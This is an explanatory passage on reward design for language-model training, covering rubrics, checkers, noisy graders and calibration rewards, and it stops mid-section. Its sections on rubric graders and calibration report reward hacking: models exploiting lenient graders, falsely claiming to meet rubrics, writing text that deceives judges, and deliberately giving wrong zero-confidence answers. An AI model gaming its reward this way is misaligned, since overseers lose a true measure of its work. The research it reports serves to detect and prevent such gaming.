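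Even without a cycle, the formula favours some people's preferences over others' when they disagree. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the fitted rewards rank answers as a *Borda count* does, by the average share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If all pairs are compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, though most people prefer A. Without C in the data, A would rank first.

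DPO has the same problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it replaces the reward model with an implicit one but has no theory of whose preferences count. A designer also can't always recover the separate groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify these groups, and that people would have to rank three or more answers.

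Individual judgments are unreliable too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a person may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Lambert adds that people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, and that how the choices appear on screen affects which one they pick.

### Checkers

A program can score the answers to some prompts by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. It gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a common procedure, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training uses each attempt's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58.

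A checker measures whether an answer passes its test, not how the model reached it, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning scores as high as a proof. It also doesn't measure whether the explanation is readable, whether the code is safe to maintain, or what the program does with inputs that no test covers. Checkers also reject some correct answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares text and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the answer key has the same number written as (6 − e²)/(6e²).

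A pass-or-fail reward can't teach a method that the model never uses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used this reward to train arithmetic models that had learned only one of the two solution methods. The models improved on the type of problem that suited their method but made essentially no progress on the other type.

### Rubrics

Advice on appealing against a parking fine has no final answer to check, but an expert can say what it should contain. A *rubric* is a list of such criteria, each with a weight. A language model, the grader, decides whether the answer meets each one, and a formula adds up the weights:

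| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the deadline for appealing | +5 | yes | yes |
| Says what evidence to send | +3 | no | no |
| Explains what happens if the appeal fails | +2 | yes | yes |
| Promises that the appeal will succeed | −4 | yes | no |

Dividing by the total positive weight, 10, gives (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3 for the first answer and 0.7 for the second. A designer can see why an answer scored badly, which they can't do with a reward model's single number.

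*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) separates fixed principles that apply to every prompt from rubrics written for each prompt. Fixed principles such as "be helpful and honest" are easier to review, but they can't include details specific to one prompt, such as the deadline for a parking appeal. Because training uses thousands of prompts, language models now write most prompt-specific rubrics. Some systems also revise the criteria as the policy improves, and Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift.

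Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built everything before training began. For each prompt, one model identified the type of task and a stronger one wrote weighted criteria. Another model extracted the requirements that code can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and wrote a small program for each. During training, every answer received three scores between 0 and 1:

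- a rubric score, with full credit for "yes", half for "part" and none for "no"
- a code score, the share of the small programs that it passed
- a global score, a grader's impression of the whole answer.

The reward was a weighted average of three scores, (rubric + code + α · global) / (2 + α). With α = 1, a rubric score of 0.8, a code score of 0.5 and a global score of 0.7 give a reward of 0.67. Weng and colleagues included the global score because an answer can meet each criterion and still be incoherent. They reduced its weight, α, during training.

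They trained four models on 13,000 prompts, and average scores over five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The largest single gain, from 59.4 to 79.8 in creative writing, comes from a benchmark graded by a language model, so part of it may reflect the biases of such graders. On two benchmarks where programs check whether the model followed instructions, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 12.1 points. These gains are harder to attribute to grader bias, although the training reward included similar checks.

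### When an error in the reward does harm

All three sources make mistakes, but a mistake matters only if it changes what the model learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted reward errors into harmful, harmless and helpful ones by working out which answers gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at the rate

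probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward).

Suppose a model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a poor one otherwise, and these deserve rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44.

| | Correct rewards | Mediocre answer marked down to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.44 | −0.98 |
| Rate for the excellent answer | 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
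| Rate for the mediocre answer | 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 | 0.30 × (−0.02) = −0.006 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre answer gains about 26 times as fast as the excellent one and soon crowds it out. Marking the mediocre answer down is a *helpful* error because only the excellent answer then gains. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can prevent an arbitrarily long delay if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

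An error in an answer's reward is usually *harmless* if the answer still scores below average, because training makes such answers less likely anyway, or if the model almost never writes that answer. An error is *harmful* if it makes a bad answer score higher than the best one. It can also be harmful if it gives a common bad answer a middling reward, because training may then stall on that answer, as it did on the mediocre one.

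The proofs cover a simple model with a single prompt, so Shang and colleagues also ran tests with real language models. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. Reward models are usually judged by their ranking accuracy, which is how often they rank a better answer above a worse one. Ignoring the errors that are harmless according to the theory usually made ranking accuracy a better predictor of improvement. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a designer can't safely choose a reward model by ranking accuracy alone.

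They also tested partial credit by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The all-or-nothing reward tends to fail when fully correct answers are so rare that the model is hardly ever rewarded.

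### Random errors and repeated ones

Training can work despite many random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed the results for the whole group of attempts with probability p. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so the average push is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 0.2 this factor is 0.6, so the average push is weaker but still in the right direction.

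The average score on other problems stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%. It stayed within about 2 points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. There were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. The pattern of errors also mattered. At a 10% noise rate, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.864 when single attempts were reversed.

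When false passes and false failures have different rates, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the factor as

1 − (share of wrong answers passed) − (share of right answers failed).

A checker that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones leaves 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7 of the signal. This formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* calls such errors random, and calls errors *systematic* if they depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, which a policy can learn to produce.

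Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems, and a faulty checker also passes any answer that contains the word "verified". If 5% of wrong answers contain the word at first, the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, as a checker with random errors might. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while one without it gets 0.3 on average. Training will therefore make the word more common until nearly every answer contains it, and the checker will then pass nearly all wrong answers. An error rate measured before training is a poor predictor of the rate afterwards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled experiments that systematic errors can slow training, stop it early or ruin the model, depending on their type.

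A wrong answer key also repeats its error, rewarding the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up. Earlier studies had reported that mathematics training hardly suffers when all the keys are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of those datasets and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. After those were removed, training on the remaining keys gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. The same model had written the wrong answers earlier, so it could easily produce them again. It therefore earned more reward on the wrong keys than on clean data, while learning less.

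They found the same with natural mistakes. In a random sample of 600 training examples for writing database queries, 62% had errors. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5–12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

### When a cheap grader is enough

A rubric with a dozen criteria needs many judgments per answer, so the cost of the grader matters. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 language models as graders and used 12 of them to train models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Three leading models then graded the trained models' answers to new questions.

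The open model Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three final judges. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma as the grader came within 1 point, on average, of the best result from any grader in the study, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. A second rule was to choose the cheapest grader that agreed with the judges at least 80% of the time. This achieved 82% of the available improvement on average, but only 46% on the full set of medical questions.

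Agreement with the judges did not reliably predict which graders would work better for training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 agreement score of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the grader gave one of the best results, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that graded its own answers ended up worse than it started. A very weak grader, with an F1 of 0.54, also left the smallest model worse than before training.

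These results show that a cheap grader can be good enough, though the researchers picked Gemma after seeing how the training runs turned out. They didn't train anything with the three expensive judges, which might have done better. They also didn't test specifically for whether the trained models exploited the grader's errors.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for grader errors that the model being trained exploited. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit and asked three leading models whether it deserved that credit.

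| | Weak grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three judges before training | 76–83% | 92% |
| New medical credits that all three judges rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New science credits that all three judges rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

Before training, the weak grader gave undeserved credit in only 10% of its medical judgments. Its mistakes were easy to repeat. It accepted answers that met half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required point, or merely mentioned the right topic. Training concentrated on these errors, so they made up a much larger share of the credit the model newly earned. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

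The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The stronger grader in the second is an open model that was also one of the 12 candidates in the first. Both found that some affordable graders work and that weak ones can do damage. A grader's suitability depends on whether its errors share a property that the model can learn to produce, and neither price nor overall agreement measures this.

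### Flaws in the rubric itself

The cheap-grader study used the same kind of rubrics to train and score its models, so it could not detect a fault in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such a fault by having the three judges compare answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

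A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% went to checking facts or penalising faults. Rubric writers can list what a good answer contains much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. The evidence is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model with better-balanced rubrics.

Training can also reward a model for claiming to meet the rubric when it hasn't. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the prompt asked for. By step 600, all eight answers earned full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric scores on those prompts gave the model no differences to learn from. When the researchers regraded the answers, they required the grader to quote the lines that supported each credit.

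Other defences change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts, and describes another method that drops some criteria at random at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Using a grader that reasons before answering doesn't remove the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against such graders learned to write text that deceived other graders as well.

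### Choosing a source

A reasonable rule is to split the goal into requirements and score each one with the most exact method that can measure it. Checkers suit requirements that a program can verify. Rubrics suit those that a person can write as yes-or-no questions about the answer. Preferences suit qualities that people recognise when they compare two answers but can't spell out.

For a computer program, tests should supply most of the reward, with a rubric for qualities such as error messages that users can understand. For advice, an expert should write or review the rubric, which should include substantial penalties for false statements and needless length. An essay needs preferences for its style and argument, and a checker for its word limit. The designer should decide whose preferences to collect. If groups of readers want different things, a separate reward model for each group will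 at least keep the disagreement visible.

If good sample answers are available, training on them first is worthwhile. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, wanted models to fill in requests to other software in the user's language, so that a Spanish food order, for example, would stay in Spanish. They designed three rewards, ranging from a nearly all-or-nothing score to a separate score for each field. Ordinary training on correct examples did about as well as reinforcement learning, and sometimes better, though the rewards helped somewhat with unfamiliar software.

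Before a long training run, the designer should collect a few hundred answers that received credit, have someone check them carefully, and compare the ones that didn't deserve it. If those answers have nothing in common, training can probably tolerate them. If they share a phrase, a format or a missing step, the designer should fix the checker or the rubric before training starts, even if such answers are still rare.

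## Rewarding an honest statement of uncertainty

A language model that answers factual questions should answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise respond "I don't know". A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else discourages abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average, so guessing is at least as good as abstaining at any level of confidence.

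Developers create the same incentive when they choose between models by accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gives little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

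| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | **20.6%** | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | **20.8%** | 63.2% |

By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

### False statements from error-free text

Accuracy scores help explain why models keep making things up. Kalai and colleagues proved that next-token training gives them this tendency in the first place, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of classifying them as valid or false. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from all plausible false statements.

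A language model can serve as the classifier. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (error rate as a classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the data give them.

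Both kinds of classifier mistake lead to false output. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If it rejects valid statements, the model gives all of them together a probability of at most |V|/|E|, though their share of the data may be far larger. When δ is small, the total probability the model gives to statements below the 1/|E| threshold is about the same as in the data, so the probability missing from the valid statements must have gone to false ones.

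Training on log loss keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling up or down all the probabilities above the threshold. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never write anything false, but its δ would be close to 1 unless the training text consisted mostly of "I don't know".

How often the classifier fails depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling does, and birthdays don't. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

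share of false answers ≥ S − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, S is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by N, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday). If S is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. For a thousand examples it is below zero and guarantees nothing.

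Facts seen once matter because their share, S, is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared in training. This result goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear so often that S is close to zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

The bound assumes that each fact has one fixed wording, and it doesn't explain every kind of invention. For example, language models often make up book and article references, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of publications. The bound also applies only while δ is small. Later training can bring the rate of invention below it by teaching a model to say "I don't know" more often than its training text does, if the reward favours doing so.

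### A price for wrong answers

The simplest repair is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

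The right penalty depends on the use, because a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, telling a model that abstaining earns 75% of the credit gives it the same incentive as setting L = 3.

They tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, each with and without a consistency check. With the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell gives the average score without the check, then with it.

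| Model | Rule unstated, wrong = 0 | Rule unstated, wrong = −1 | Rule stated, wrong = 0 | Rule stated, wrong = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | **0.71** / 0.61 | 0.43 / **0.52** | 0.71 / **0.73** | 0.46 / **0.55** |
| GPT-5 | **0.49** / 0.42 | 0.05 / **0.28** | 0.50 / **0.51** | 0.18 / **0.30** |
| Grok 4 | **0.49** / 0.36 | 0.02 / **0.21** | 0.49 / **0.51** | 0.22 / **0.26** |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | **0.37** / 0.34 | 0.07 / **0.14** | 0.46 / **0.47** | 0.14 / **0.17** |

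When answers were scored on plain accuracy and the question didn't state this rule, the check did worse for all four models because it replaced some right answers with abstentions. When the question stated the rule, the check did better for all four. Part of this reversal comes from a change in the method, because when the stated rule gave no credit for abstaining, the check picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. When wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, the check did better even if the question didn't mention the penalty.

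Stating the rule had a clearer effect on the models without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated that wrong answers were penalised. When told that only right answers count, GPT-5-mini cut its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5% and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. At penalties of 3 and 9, the models adjusted too little. Without the check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

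### Rewarding a stated probability

A model trained with one penalty learns only whether its chance of being right is above one threshold, but different users need different thresholds. A stated probability can serve all of them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

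where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier loss, a proper scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

The best policy under this reward is both accurate and calibrated. For any given answer, q affects only the Brier loss, which is lowest on average when q equals the true chance p. With that confidence, the expected reward is

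p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance and another 30%, they earn 0.36 and 0.09 with honest confidences. Claiming certainty in the better answer would earn only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text often lacked facts needed to be sure of the answer. They tested the model on 1,000 questions with both paragraphs included. To measure *calibration error*, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

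A model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A model also trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy is much smaller than the margins of error, which are about 3 points for each model.

The model trained on correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, roughly its failure rate, because it almost always stated a confidence near 100%. Its training had not rewarded it for doing otherwise. Damani and colleagues also tested a stronger baseline, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model was trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07, slightly worse than that of the single model trained with the combined reward.

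They then tested the same models on six other datasets without further training.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | **0.34** |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | **0.06** |
| GPQA (expert science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | **0.16** |
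| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | **0.19** |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | **0.09** | 0.30 |

The Brier term improved calibration on four of the six datasets but made it much worse on CommonsenseQA. A model that claims near-certainty about everything happens to be nearly calibrated on that dataset. The model trained with the Brier term must mostly have understated its confidence there, because only 9% of its answers were wrong. The calibration error of 0.34 on SimpleQA is also large in absolute terms, so a designer should check these confidences before relying on them for a new kind of question.

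Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy barely changed. When other starting models were trained on HotpotQA, the Brier term reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

Before stating its confidence, the trained model writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with its answer. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip this step, calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and the responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward seems to account for most of the gain. They also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told this model to answer every question,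 its confidences had a calibration error of 0.31, which fits the idea that training with a single threshold teaches a model little about the rest of the confidence scale.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero has a perfect Brier score. The reward for correctness has to outweigh this attraction, and a small change to the formula can upset the balance. Suppose a designer who cares strongly about calibration doubles the Brier penalty, and the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. An honest attempt then earns

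0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.8²) + 0.8 × (−2 × 0.2²) = −0.12.

| Reward | Honest attempt, confidence 20% | Deliberate nonsense, confidence 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier | **0.04** | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.12 | **0** |

Under the doubled penalty, the honest attempt earns 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model earns more by answering those questions with nonsense. Without any reward for correctness, it should do this for every question it isn't certain about. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, both its accuracy and its calibration error fell to zero.

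Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model has no incentive to misstate its confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose exactly when three conditions hold:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c for every c between 0 and 1.
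2. This common value is never positive, so f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows.
3. As c approaches 0, f is at least as large as g.

Together, the first two conditions ensure that no stated confidence is a better choice than the honest one. If the common value is always negative, honest confidence is the only best choice. Rewarding correctness alone meets all three conditions, but the common value is then zero and every stated confidence earns the same reward.

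The third condition prevents deliberate errors. Under the first condition, the expected reward for an honest answer, c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c), has a slope of f(c) − g(c). This slope never decreases as c grows, so if it isn't negative near zero, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. With k times the Brier penalty, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so k can be at most 1, which is the value Damani and colleagues use. Log loss fails at any weight because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. A designer can still use log loss by setting a minimum confidence and a small enough weight.

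Tan and colleagues also connected these rewards to the abstention thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Score the model at every threshold t between 0 and 1, treat it as answering wherever its confidence c is above t, and give each threshold a weight w(t). The total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these become 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², the reward of Damani and colleagues. Apart from added constants, every reward that meets the three conditions has this form for some w, so choosing between them again means choosing which thresholds to weight most.

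In their experiments, models learned to give up. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random, and measured its accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
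| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than with training on correctness alone, as we would expect if it gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. By the end of training, the Qwen model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

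The theory identifies rewards that a model can exploit, but not when the model will learn to exploit them. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every difficulty. On another set, BigMath, it did almost no harm, although the model solved only a third of its hard problems. Damani and colleagues had similarly mixed results with log loss. In a toy guessing game, their model learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, but on HotpotQA it reached 59.5% accuracy.

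A reward that meets all three conditions can also reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested one that penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier term does. The Qwen model trained with it solved 33% of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when trained on correctness alone. Calibration scores won't reveal such losses, because giving up improves them. A designer should therefore track accuracy on hard questions and the share of answers with a confidence near zero.

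### Several answers with probabilities

A doctor who reads "tuberculosis, 40%" will want to know what the other 60% consists of. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to give several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is

number of right answers − average of (qᵢ − correctᵢ)².

One of their models gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. If tuberculosis were the only correct diagnosis, this response would earn 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82. Each answer can earn a full point, but its Brier penalty is divided by three, which keeps the penalty well below the limit that Tan and colleagues derived.

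Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 medical cases, most of which have several plausible diagnoses. They trained one version to give a set of three diagnoses and another to give a single diagnosis with a confidence. The multi-answer model's sets contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses and took 510 tokens. Three separate responses from the single-answer model contained an average of 0.65 and took 1,378 tokens. But the multi-answer model's first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so it is a worse choice for a user who will act on one diagnosis. On short programming tasks, the multi-answer model did better on both measures. It produced 1.38 working programs per set, compared with 0.89, and its first program worked 48% of the time, compared with 27%.

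Calibration was good on the medical cases but poor on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. On those questions, the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its sets of three answers contained the right one. The calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. A lower total would earn more reward in such cases, but Puri and colleagues found that training didn't overcome the model's initial tendency.

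### Long answers with many claims

These rewards work for answers that are either right or wrong. If a biography makes 30 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 21%. Stating a single confidence of 21% would be honest, but it wouldn't show a reader which claims to check.

The obvious alternative is to score each claim separately. Tan and colleagues describe a method that attaches a confidence to every sentence and scores that confidence with log loss, based on whether a judge finds the sentence factual, but it prioritises calibration over accuracy.

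Scoring each claim separately also affects which claims a model makes. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, ten useful claims that each have a 90% chance of being correct earn an expected total of 8.1, or an average of 0.81. Adding ten statements that nobody would doubt, such as that the subject was once a child, raises the total to 18.1 and the average to 0.905, so rewarding either one encourages padding. Rewarding the average also discourages useful but uncertain claims. A claim with a 60% chance of being correct earns an expected 0.36 and lowers the average, even if readers would have wanted it with a warning. The designer therefore has to score how useful the claims are as well as how well the stated confidences fit them.

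Claims also depend on each other, since a wrong year of birth makes every age in the text wrong. Some are partly true, or express doubt with a word such as "probably" instead of a number. Kalai and colleagues leave such hedged language to future work, and Tan and colleagues do the same for partial credit. Tan and colleagues also leave open what a model should do when a question can't be answered from the information given. It could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess and state a confidence near zero. The designer has to decide this before training, because the answer key must treat one as correct.

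Most claims in a long text have no answer key, so a judge has to decide which ones are true. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that a judge without access to the answers gave solutions to hard mathematics problems an average 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were. If a judge like this labelled the claims, a model could match its verdicts perfectly and still be overconfident about the facts.

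## Testing whether a higher score still means a better result

A model that learns to satisfy a lenient judge can score higher without getting its facts right more often. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising it. A designer also needs to know how far a particular score can rise before it stops tracking the goal.

### Picking the best of n answers

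*Best-of-n selection* is the simplest way to optimise a score. A model writes n answers to a prompt, and the designer keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, and a larger n means harder optimisation. To see what happens to the chosen answer, write

score = quality + error.

Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scorer A rates every answer with a random error drawn independently from the same bell curve. Scorer B rates 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the other one enormously, by an amount that varies widely and is unrelated to its quality.

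| n | Average score of A's choice | Average quality of A's choice | Average quality of B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | **2.27** |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | **2.72** | 0.00 |

In a trial on 100 answers, scorer B has a 90% chance of making no mistakes, while scorer A's ratings correlate with quality at only 0.71. B is the better choice for batches of up to 100 answers, and most designers would pick it. In a batch of 1,000, however, there is a 63% chance that B wildly overrates at least one answer, and that answer is selected regardless of its quality. A proxy can agree with the goal on nearly all ordinary outputs and still fail on the highest-scoring ones, because selection favours outputs with large errors.

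Scorer A's errors are common but rarely extreme, so quality keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the rule for independent bell-curve errors. Each extra point of score brings an expected gain in quality of

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error),

which is one half here. The score exaggerates the improvement but never points the wrong way.

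The shape of the curve depends on the scorer's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that adds the same amount to every answer does no harm, because the answers stay in the same order. It also cites an analysis in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. Scorer B would produce a recovery if it overrated every faulty answer by the same large amount. Quality would drop to about 0.9 at n = 3,000 and return to about 1.5 at n = 10,000, where a batch contains about ten faulty answers and the scorer picks the best of them.

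In practice, scoring errors often depend on the answer being scored. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a language-model judge's error into random noise and a bias towards features such as length or flattery. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that increases the bias instead of the quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better. It will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping.

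### When a penalty for drifting fails

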